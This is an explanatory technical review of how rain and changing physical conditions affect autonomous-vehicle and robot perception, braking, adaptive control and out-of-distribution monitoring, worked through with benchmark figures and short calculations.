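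Li and colleagues call 75.7% a new record for this kind of adaptation, but a public leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *domain-adaptation-on-cityscapes-to-acdc*, lists 78.8% for SoRA and 77.6% for Rein. Both are older methods designed to work without images from the new condition. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. In the 2026 comparison above, Rein scores only 72.5% in rain, and less in snow and at night.

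An average over classes can also rise while an important class gets worse. Li and colleagues' method scored higher than WA2Net, the best earlier method in their table, on people (77.2% against 72.8%) but lower on road (90.2% against 94.5%).

### From light to violent rain

The World Meteorological Organization calls rain light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent above that. Yang and colleagues' four storms had rates between 56.8 and 76.0 mm per hour. ACDC's place on this scale is unclear because Yang and colleagues describe its rain as light in their text but heavy in a table.

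Heavier rain changes the picture in more ways than blurring it. In light rain, the road is wet and a few drops sit on the windscreen. In heavy rain, the drops are larger but still have clear edges, and distant buildings fade as if in fog. Each sweep of the wipers leaves a thin film of water that blurs the scene.

In violent rain, the falling water obscures much nearer objects than lighter rain does, and new drops land on the windscreen almost as soon as the wiper has passed. The drops merge into sheets of running water with no clear edges. These sheets vary in thickness, so they bend light by different amounts and distort whatever is behind them. Learning to ignore separate drops may therefore do little to help a network deal with running water.

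Yang and colleagues tested 12 image methods on 100 labelled frames from these storms. All 12 had been trained on labelled images of clear streets, and four had also been trained on unlabelled frames from the storms. Rein scored highest at 62.4%, followed by DINOv2 features at 59.8%. HGFormer scored only 53.0%, compared with 72.0% in ACDC's rain. That 19-point gap can't be attributed to the extra rain alone, because the two figures come from different cities with slightly different lists of classes, and ERF has no clear images of the same Singapore streets.

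The overall scores average over large differences between classes. Rein scored 93.3% for road and 89.9% for cars, but 48.1% for pedestrians and 18.0% for riders. In one example, running water completely blurred a car. DINOv2 labelled it as a fence. Rein, the best method overall, labelled it as road, which would give a planner no reason to brake.

Wipers clear the view for a moment, so a system that remembers recent frames might fill in what the water hides. The three video methods in the study scored only 26.8% to 36.5%, but this was a poor test of the idea because they used small, fast networks whose labelled training images came from simulated streets in clear weather. The dataset is also small, amounting to about 16 minutes of driving at 15 frames per second.

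### The distance at which a camera is reliable

On a test track, researchers can keep the place and the objects fixed and change only the weather. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers spray artificial rain over more than 200 metres of track. A test vehicle filmed a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres, producing a dataset of 1,231 images called SensorRainFall.

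They wanted a measure in metres, because a car needs to detect an obstacle while it still has room to stop. For each image, they multiply the network's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 gets a quality score of 0.56. The reliable distance is then

the largest distance x at which P(quality at x > q) > p,

where q is the quality the user demands and p is how often the network must achieve it.

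Suppose the quality averages 0.65 at 60 metres and 0.55 at 80 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at both. With q = 0.5, the network passes about 93% of the time at 60 metres and 69% at 80 metres. A user who requires p = 0.5 can rely on it at 80 metres, but one who requires p = 0.9 can rely on it only at 60 metres. The overall score averages the reliable distance over many values of q and p.

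The table gives this average for five networks detecting the car.

| Average reliable distance (m) | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Daytime rain shortened the distance by 7% for Grounding DINO and 45% for Deformable DETR. The best and worst networks on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night, so a developer who chose a detector from its clear-weather results would have picked the worst one for rain at night.

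Jiang and colleagues did not report results for a clear night, so the night columns combine the effects of darkness and rain. It is also unclear how hard it was raining, because *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives 64 mm per hour, which counts as violent rain, in the main text but two settings, 20 and 40 mm per hour, in the supplement.

Results for the dummy pedestrian were worse and less consistent. On a clear day, the five detectors averaged between 14 and 27 metres. GLIP's distance rose from 27.4 metres on a clear day to 34.5 in the rain, which is hard to explain as an effect of rain. At night in the rain without streetlights, five other networks, which trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box, all had a reliable distance of zero. None of the networks had extra training on these images, and a detector built for driving might do considerably better. The dummy wore a plastic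 poncho in every run to protect it from the water, and the poncho created a halo that made the dummy easier to see.

### Lidar and radar

SensorRainFall's test vehicle also carried lidar and radar, but Jiang and colleagues published reliable distances only for camera images. Other teams have recorded with several sensors at once. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) builds on recordings made under the sprinklers at CARISSMA, by day and by night, with two kinds of lidar, a radar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. Xia and colleagues use RainSense, which has 728 sets of readings from several sensors in natural rain of up to 20 mm per hour. From these they extract the number of lidar points on a target and the strength of the reflections.

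We can use the echo formula given earlier to estimate roughly how much range lidar loses in rain. Suppose a lidar can only just detect a dark car 150 metres away in dry air. Rain of 10 mm per hour would cut that range to about 113 metres if all the drops were 1 mm across, and to about 136 metres if they were 2 mm across. These calculations leave out water on the sensor's window and false echoes from nearby drops. Lidar supplies its own light, so unlike a camera it loses little at night.

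Rain affects radar less than lidar because radar's waves are longer. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, several times the width of a small raindrop, whereas lidar's are around a thousandth of a millimetre. But radar gives a much coarser picture, which makes it harder to tell a pedestrian from a signpost.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of obstacles on a rainy drive. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same obstacle only 1% of the time, and a car that braked whenever either detected something would miss a tenth as many obstacles as a car with one sensor.

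But cloudbursts impair both sensors at once. Suppose a cloudburst lasts for a tenth of the drive, and each sensor misses 82% of obstacles during it and 2% the rest of the time. Each sensor still misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both now miss the same obstacle 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8% of the time. The second sensor removes only about a third of the misses overall, and a smaller share during the cloudburst.

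Radar is a better sensor to pair with a camera in heavy rain. A thermal camera might help at night, as Guo and colleagues' simulated version did in fog and glare. The network that combines the sensors also has to learn when each one is unreliable. If all its training drives were sunny, the camera was nearly always right, so the network had few camera errors to learn from.

The rule for combining detections also involves a trade-off. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. A car that brakes only when both agree avoids many false alarms, but in the cloudburst example it misses 13.2% of obstacles, more than either sensor misses alone.

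### From seeing to braking

Real rain clearly makes it harder for cameras to recognise and locate things, though how much harder varies greatly between networks. Whether a car drives safely depends on what it does with the poorer information. At 20 metres per second, the braking distance is 29 metres on the dry road described earlier and 51 metres on the wet one. With Deformable DETR's reliable distances in daylight, a car could travel 76 metres before it had to brake on a clear day and 6 metres in the rain, which would take 0.3 seconds.

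Grounding DINO's detection distance hardly changed in daytime rain, but the longer braking distance would still cut the car's margin from 64 to 36 metres. On a rainy night, it detects reliably only up to 29.6 metres, too short a distance to stop from that speed. At 50 km/h, the car could brake in about 25 metres. Whether the car is safe with this detector could therefore depend on whether the planner slows down. ACDC, ERF and SensorRainFall don't test that decision, because they score only the labels, outlines and boxes that a network produces.

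Tests of complete cars do include the driving decision. In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA) sprayed water onto the windscreens of production cars that had driver-assistance systems. At 56 km/h, automatic emergency braking failed to prevent a collision in 33% of runs. At 72 km/h, the lane-keeping systems let the car leave its lane in 69% of runs. The systems are now at least five years old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current cars.

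A collision count alone also doesn't show whether the camera missed the obstacle or the software detected it and braked too late. The water was on the windscreen and not the road, so the tyres had their normal grip. With the friction values used above, stopping from 56 km/h takes about 18 metres on a dry road and 31 on a wet one, so some of the cars that stopped in time might have crashed in real rain.

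## Experiments in which the weather changes the physics

Rain lengthens a car's braking distance however well the car sees. On a level road, the tyres can slow a car of mass m with a force of at most μmg, where μ is again the grip between tyre and road. Over a distance d, that force has to remove the car's kinetic energy, so μmg × d = ½mv². The mass cancels, which gives the braking formula used earlier,

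d = v² / (2μg).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the braking distance is 29 metres on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and 51 metres on a wet one (μ = 0.4). The Highway Code's guidance is more cautious, with stopping distances in the wet at least double those on dry roads.

Suppose a policy learned on dry roads to brake hard 29 metres before a stationary vehicle. On the wet road, the car would hit the vehicle at 13 metres per second, or 47 km/h. A better camera would not help, because the policy already had the exact distance.

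Gentle driving can hide the problem. An expert who slows by 3 metres per second every second needs 67 metres to stop and a grip of only about 0.3. A policy that copied this would also stop in time on the wet road, but it would fail when something appeared at short range, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

### Planning for the worst plausible physics

One answer is to always drive as if the road had the lowest grip the car might plausibly meet. This applies the worst-case reasoning of distributionally robust optimisation to a physical quantity. It is safe as long as the real grip never falls below the chosen value, but it makes the car slow. A car that must be able to stop within 51 metres at μ = 0.2 can drive at no more than 14 metres per second, even on a dry road where 26 would be safe.

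Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, used a simulator to measure how much time a car loses when its controller assumes the worst-case grip. The track was 2.4 km long, and after a short dry stretch its friction coefficient, μ, varied between 0.3 and 0.8. A controller that assumed μ = 1.0 throughout crashed at 200 metres, and one that assumed 0.6 crashed at 262 metres. A third assumed the worst case, 0.3, and finished the lap in 202.7 seconds. The researchers' own controller, which estimated μ as it drove, finished in 153.2 seconds, so the worst-case controller took 32% longer.

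The test favoured worst-case planning, because its assumed grip of 0.3 was exactly the lowest on the track. Developers of a real car would not know that figure. If they chose 0.2 to be safe, the car would be even slower and could still skid on a patch of ice with less grip than that.

Robot developers often use a milder version, domain randomisation of the physics, which varies quantities such as friction and mass during training. This optimises average performance rather than the worst case, but it also encourages caution. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) explain in *RAPTOR* that a policy without information about which drone it is flying has to choose actions that would save the least agile one. The loss of performance can be small if the range is narrow. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), researchers trained one walking policy with friction between 0.6 and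 1.0 and another with friction fixed at 1.0. The robot walked more steadily on a wet vinyl sheet with the first policy, and about equally well on carpet with either. It slipped with both when walking backwards.

### Neural-Fly

A system can instead infer the physics while it acts. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this for a drone. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) still names their method as the most prominent of its kind.

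Engineers can calculate how thrust and gravity move a drone, but wind adds a force f that is hard to model. It depends on the wind w and on the drone's own state x, which includes its speed, tilt and rotor commands. Neural-Fly approximates this force as

f(x, w) ≈ φ(x) a(w).

Here φ is a neural network used for all winds. During flight, its weights stay fixed while the controller fits the 12 coefficients in a, which describe the current wind.

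In a simplified case, the wind force is φ multiplied by a single coefficient, a. If φ is 2 at the drone's current tilt and the measured wind force is 3 newtons, then a is 1.5. When the drone changes its tilt and φ falls to 1, the controller can immediately predict a force of 1.5 newtons. A controller that estimated only the total force would keep countering 3 newtons until its measurements reflected the change.

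To collect training data, the researchers flew the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. Training then repeats three steps:

1. It takes two batches of data from one wind and finds the coefficients that best fit the first batch.
2. It adjusts φ so that the same coefficients predict the forces in the second batch better.
3. It trains another network to guess the wind from φ's output, and penalises φ when the guess is right.

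The penalty in the third step is meant to stop φ from using the drone's tilt to recognise each training wind. A drone leans into the wind, so its tilt indicates how strong the wind is. If φ relied on tilt, it would predict the wrong force when the same tilt occurred in a different wind.

During flight, the controller subtracts the predicted wind force from its command and updates its estimate â of the coefficients 50 times a second. The rate of change is

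dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero, which keeps them stable when the flight provides little information about them. The second reduces the gap between the predicted force φâ and the measured force y. The third responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and speed. P and R control how strongly the estimate reacts. P is larger when the coefficients are more uncertain, and R is larger when the measurements are noisier.

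The researchers flew the drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel with 1,296 fans. They compared Neural-Fly with a conventional controller, which corrects for accumulated position errors, and with two adaptive controllers, L1 and INDI, which estimate the total unexplained force directly.

| Mean distance from the path (cm) | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
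| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including the three conditions beyond its training data. Its error was 35% lower than INDI's on average, but the advantage fell from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest training wind. A version whose network was trained on flights of a smaller drone did nearly as well, with an error of 9.4 cm in the strongest wind. This suggests that φ captured general features of how air pushes on drones.

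In another test, the drone flew in wind averaging 3.1 metres per second through narrow gates with about 10 cm to spare. The mean error of 8.7 cm in the strongest wind would have used up most of that clearance.

### What the error bound requires

O'Connell and colleagues also proved a limit on the drone's distance from its path. The distance converges exponentially to at most

the largest value over time of C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖).

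Here, d is the part of the wind force that φa cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise, and ȧ is how fast the right coefficients change as the wind changes. The term λ‖a‖ comes from pulling the coefficients towards zero. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the drone, the network and the controller's settings. Unlike the T²ε limit for imitation, this one does not grow with the length of the flight, because the controller keeps correcting its errors.

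The bound is useful only if the wind force has roughly the assumed form. Any force can be written as φa plus a remainder d, so the theorem can still hold in an unfamiliar wind, but d may be so large that the bound is worthless. Recordings in winds up to 6.1 metres per second don't show how large d will be at 12 metres per second. O'Connell and colleagues prove that for a smooth enough force, some φ with enough outputs makes d as small as desired. Their proof does not show that training on 12 minutes of flight will find such a φ, or that the four outputs in their network are enough. Even with a perfect φ, a sudden gust makes ȧ large.

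The theorem also assumes that the motors deliver whatever force the controller commands. The drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight. Staying aloft takes a vertical force equal to its weight, which leaves at most √(2.2² − 1²) = 1.96 times its weight to resist a sideways wind. A stronger push would carry the drone off course no matter how accurate its coefficients were. O'Connell and colleagues left such limits to future work.

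Tyre friction has a similar limit, μmg. A car that correctly infers μ = 0.4 can plan for a braking distance of 51 metres, but it cannot stop in less. The model can also have the wrong form. A car in floodwater is also subject to buoyancy and drag, which no value of μ describes.

### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used the recent movement of a 12 kg four-legged robot to infer the terrain under it. The robot walks without a camera. They trained its policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, giving it 17 measurements of the robot's body and surroundings, including friction, load and motor strength. A small network compressed these into eight numbers.

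A real robot cannot measure most of these quantities directly, so another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. This works because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete. The network updates its estimate ten times a second, but the weights of all the networks stay fixed.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the same varied conditions but without any estimate of them succeeded in 62.4%, and one given their true values succeeded in 76.2%. Most of the test conditions were familiar from training, since friction ranged from 0.04 to 6.0 in testing and from 0.05 to 4.5 in training.

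The real robot, with its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It never failed on sand or mud, and it got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had no stairs. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. Without the estimate, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but failed to move forward.

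Both methods respond to evidence from current conditions, but only Neural-Fly keeps correcting its estimate against a measured force. In rapid motor adaptation, the estimating network gets no such correction after training, so its estimate can stay wrong for as long as the robot walks on ground unlike anything in the simulator. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet.

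### Newer work on wind and terrain

RAPTOR, developed by Eschmann and colleagues, builds the inference into a single small network with memory. They trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated drone, then trained one network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. It flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kg. Outdoors, in winds of about 7 metres per second, with gusts up to 10, the researchers saw no signs of instability.

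They also tested it on a simulated drone whose thrust was about 12 times its weight, although the ratio never exceeded 5 in training. The network kept control but made substantial height errors. Tracking became excellent when they limited the thrust to 5 times the weight, which suggests that the unfamiliar ratio caused the errors.

Other recent work keeps Neural-Fly's combination of known physics, a learned part and in-flight correction. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) uses nearly the same form of update rule as Neural-Fly for a drone with an arm. In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), the learned correction stays at zero until it passes a validation check. Adaptation made a difference of only 1.9% without wind and helped more as the wind grew, so it did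 little harm in conditions the original controller already handled.

Evidence from beyond the training range is still limited. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) reports a correction that reduced wind error in simulation by 43.9% inside the training range and by 47.9% at a single steady wind speed 30% above it. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) states that its method does not handle disturbances outside the training range, and it offers no formal guarantee of stability.

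Walking robots can fail when the physics differs too much from their original training. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-legged robot whose policy had learned in a simulator with randomised physics. The robot failed every trial on an oily surface and every trial with a 15 kg load. The researchers then used about 30 minutes of real data to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, and trained the policy further inside that model. After this, the robot succeeded in all five trials on oil and four of five with the load. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true success rate of 55%. A car would also need a safe place away from traffic to collect such data on skidding.

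### Estimating grip before it is needed

The adaptive car of Zhou and colleagues estimates grip from wheel slip, the difference between how fast the driven wheels turn and how fast the car moves. On a slippery road, the wheels slip more for the same tyre force. The controller uses this relation to update its grip estimate, then plans a new speed.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if the car starts within 0.05 metres per second of its planned speed, it stays within that margin even while the grip estimate is wrong. The proof assumes that the unknown quantities stay within known limits, that the tyres are not sliding, and that the car can produce the commanded force. The guarantee covers only the error in speed, not the distance to the lane edge or an obstacle. When the measurements suggest that the tyres are sliding, the controller stops fitting and gradually lowers its estimate of the available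 grip.

Gentle driving reveals little about grip. In the tyre model that Zhou and colleagues use, a force equal to 3% of the load on the tyre produces about 1% more slip at μ = 0.4 than at μ = 0.7. At 35% of the load, as in firm braking, the difference is 38%. A car cruising down a straight wet road may therefore get no clear evidence of low grip until it brakes hard, and if it first does so 29 metres from a stationary vehicle, the correct estimate comes too late.

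Developers could combine the two answers by assuming low grip whenever it rains and raising the estimate only when there is evidence from the tyres of more grip. The simulated car instead started by assuming high grip, μ = 1.0. It stayed in its lane through the first slippery section, but it did not have to stop for anything there.

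## Experiments on warning systems: can a model tell that conditions are unfamiliar?

A car that assumes low grip in rain must first detect the rain. A rain sensor can do that, but it can't show whether the driving network performs badly in this particular rain. Developers who can't guarantee good driving in new conditions could at least add a monitor, a program that checks for signs of trouble and makes the car slow down, hand over to a person or stop.

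### Four kinds of detector

Most monitors calculate a score for each camera frame and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ in what the score measures.

The simplest measure is the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a number z_k for each class k and converts these numbers into probabilities,

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the monitor might raise an alarm whenever it drops below 70%.

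A network can be confident and wrong. The formula divides 100% among the classes the network knows and leaves nothing for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

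Shortcuts can make this worse. Suppose a network has learned to brake for dark patches, and its score for braking is twice the darkness of the road, while its score for driving on is 0. A shadow with a darkness of 1 gives a confidence in braking of 88%. Wet asphalt with a darkness of 3, far darker than anything in training, gives 99.8%, so the network is more confident about the image that is less like its training data.

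A second approach is to train several networks on the same recordings with different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. Filos and colleagues found this disagreement useful as a warning before crashes in CARLA. In other simulated drives, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that such an ensemble detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks. But five networks need about five times the computation of one, and they won't disagree if they all rely on the same shortcut.

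Other detectors measure how far an image is from the training data. They use a network's internal features, the list of numbers z that it calculates just before its answer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

distance = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average list for class c in training and Σ describes how the features vary around it. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

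This method fails if the network never learned the features that would reveal the difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They then used this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one, was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

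Detectors based on reconstruction error use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced one such detector, SelfOracle. Its autoencoder trains on the same images as the driving network, so if those images show sunny roads, it should rebuild sunny roads well and rainy ones badly. *MarMot* (2023) explains that the error score is the difference between the original and rebuilt images across all pixels and colour channels.

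In 72 simulations with changes such as rain, snow and nightfall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. Its false alarm rate was 1%, but this was measured in normal conditions, so it excludes false alarms in rain that the car could have handled.

### Confidence in new conditions

A confidence threshold makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To measure the calibration error described earlier, researchers usually group predictions with similar confidence, calculate the error within each group, and average it across the groups. If a network is 90% confident in its prediction for every rainy image but right for only 60% of them, its calibration error on those images is 0.30.

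*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. Its image tests used 16 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths, and calibration got worse with stronger damage for every method. Temperature scaling, one of the methods tested, divides every z_k by a constant T that developers choose using familiar data. It worked well on familiar images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage increased. Ensembles of ten networks did best in most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

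*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers, unlike older ones, are underconfident on familiar photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which suggests an average confidence of about 77%. Their calibration improved as damage to the photographs increased.

A network's confidence can be about right on damaged images even if the network doesn't recognise that conditions are unfamiliar. Damage lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident can end up well calibrated. Recalibrating on familiar images removes the initial underconfidence, which can make calibration on damaged images worse. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error under the strongest damage by 0.034.

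Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 networks on real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of these fine-tuned networks were the best calibrated, in line with the 2019 result about ensembles. But improving calibration in the new conditions often made it worse in the familiar ones.

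Recalibrating on clear images alone still does little to improve calibration in bad weather. In tests on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.400 under cloud before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Developers would need to measure calibration in real rain, since artificial rain can be misleading here too, as the contrast between SHIFT and BDD100K showed.

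### Detectors tested on rain

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that use frozen features from large pretrained networks. A second model, a normalizing flow, learned how likely different features were in clear street images. The detector raised an alarm when a new image had unlikely features.

Each threshold was set so that the monitor accepted 95% of clear images. The table shows how many bad-weather images the monitor accepted, so lower numbers are better.

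| Bad-weather images accepted as familiar (%) | Artificial drops on the lens | Real rain (ACDC) | Real snow (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0 | 35 | 4 |
| CLIP | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| DINO | 0 | 58 | 34 |
| DINOv2 | 35 | 58 | 28 |

Grounding DINO detected every image with artificial drops but missed about a third of those with real rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial images have obvious drops on the lens, while ACDC's show rain only in the surroundings. A developer who tested only on artificial rain would have preferred Grounding DINO to CLIP, even though CLIP did better in real rain. The monitors had also learned from ACDC's clear images, so they could not detect the rainy ones by recognising a different camera or region.

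DINOv2 did worst on the artificial drops and tied for last in real rain. Frozen features help a driving policy because they hardly change with the weather, but this may also explain DINOv2's poor results, since it leaves a weather detector little signal to use.

The ranking of methods isn't settled either. A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 compared the accuracy and running time of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, using three artificial weather changes and four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small alterations designed to fool a network. Detectors based on distance did best overall, followed closely by those that estimate how likely an image is. Reconstruction error was less reliable. But distance methods depend on the quality of the features they compare. When Keser and colleagues tested one on artificial rain, using features from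 a street-segmentation network, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance.

The 95% setting would also be hard to use in practice. The monitor rejects 5% of clear images, so at ten frames a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average on a sunny day.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

These results all concern whether an image is unfamiliar, but safety depends on whether the car will make a mistake. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the two can differ by imagining a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones.

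One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Given 1,000 of each, the perfect detector flags all the brightened images, including about 804 that the classifier gets right, so about four out of five of its alarms are unnecessary. It accepts all the ordinary images and so misses the classifier's 63 errors on them, catching 196 of the 259 errors in total, or 76%.

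Failing to detect mild weather changes does less harm than such figures suggest. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that light fog was difficult to detect but also had little effect on how well networks labelled street scenes.

Keser and colleagues checked whether their monitor also picked out images that cause errors. They took a segmentation network trained on German streets and tested it on Indian ones. The network scored 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor's ratings therefore carry some information about errors, but six points is a small gain for discarding three quarters of the images.

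The link between unfamiliarity and failure can be weaker for robots that act. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five OOD detectors to predict when a robot policy would fail. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. This measure averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. One detector reached 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks with a real robot.

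A monitor can instead look for novelty that matters to the policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the policy's internal description of each observation. A small network is trained to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on descriptions from successful runs. The two outputs are similar on familiar observations and diverge on new ones. The monitor adds up this divergence over a short time window. It should ignore changes that the policy's description leaves out, such as a new wall colour, but it will also miss a pedestrian if the description leaves one out.

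### When danger is rare

Even a monitor that looks accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, and one frame in 10,000 is dangerous. Over a million frames:

| | Dangerous frames | Safe frames |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is less than 1%. At ten frames a second, a million frames is about 28 hours of driving, so there would be a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

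Catching every dangerous frame would add only five real alarms, so it would barely help. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The same monitor would be much more useful in heavy rain. If one frame in 100 were dangerous, 49% of its alarms would be real. This assumes the false alarm rate stays at 1%, but rain may raise it. In robot tests, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes worked well after someone bumped the camera. In other changed conditions, most methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

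Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many false ones. If frames were independent, requiring three in a row would cut the false alarm rate to one in a million and still catch 86% of dangers lasting at least three frames. Real frames are not independent, because a puddle that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Waiting for more frames also delays the warning, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres while a monitor collects ten frames.

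### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what the car does about it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose a rule for object detectors that makes the trade-off explicit. A user chooses λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. If a detection has a probability p of being real, ignoring it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore keep it whenever

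p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

The monitor above raises about 105 false alarms for each real one, so responding to its alarms is worthwhile only if preventing one accident justifies that many needless responses. This is plausible if the response is easing off the accelerator, but not if it is an emergency stop on a motorway.

Taylor and colleagues also measured how many false alarms result from keeping misses low in bad conditions. They used conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, to hold the average share of missed objects below 20%. With a threshold set on clear days, the system missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, and getting back below 20% led to between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. In a separate set of images showing fog, rain, snow and sand, setting a threshold for each condition led to only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. This approach requires the system to identify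 the current condition, however, and when they tried to identify the weather from the camera alone, they could not isolate fog.

Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, adjust the threshold continuously, so that a car can keep using its camera in poor conditions but reports possible pedestrians more readily. Their monitor calculates 12 simple properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and a normalizing flow estimates how typical the combination is of the training data. With L for this estimate, the detector reports a pedestrian if its confidence exceeds

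½ tanh(α(L − τ)) + ½,

where τ and α set the midpoint and steepness. At L = τ the threshold is 50%. For an image that is less typical by 1/α, it falls to 12%.

The researchers prefer false alarms because a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but nobody notices a missed one. The monitor responded to all six kinds of artificial damage they tried, including darkness, blur and dirt on the lens. The same method with features from a standard image network could not reliably detect any of them. The researchers did not test rain. Lowering the threshold also cannot recover a pedestrian to whom the detector assigns no confidence.

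SelfOracle's longest warning is six seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 120 metres. Braking on the wet road described earlier takes 51 metres, so a person taking over would have to start braking within about three and a half seconds. Someone who was reading would have to look up and understand the scene in that time. A handover therefore suits rain that gets worse over several minutes, but a sudden danger needs an automatic response.

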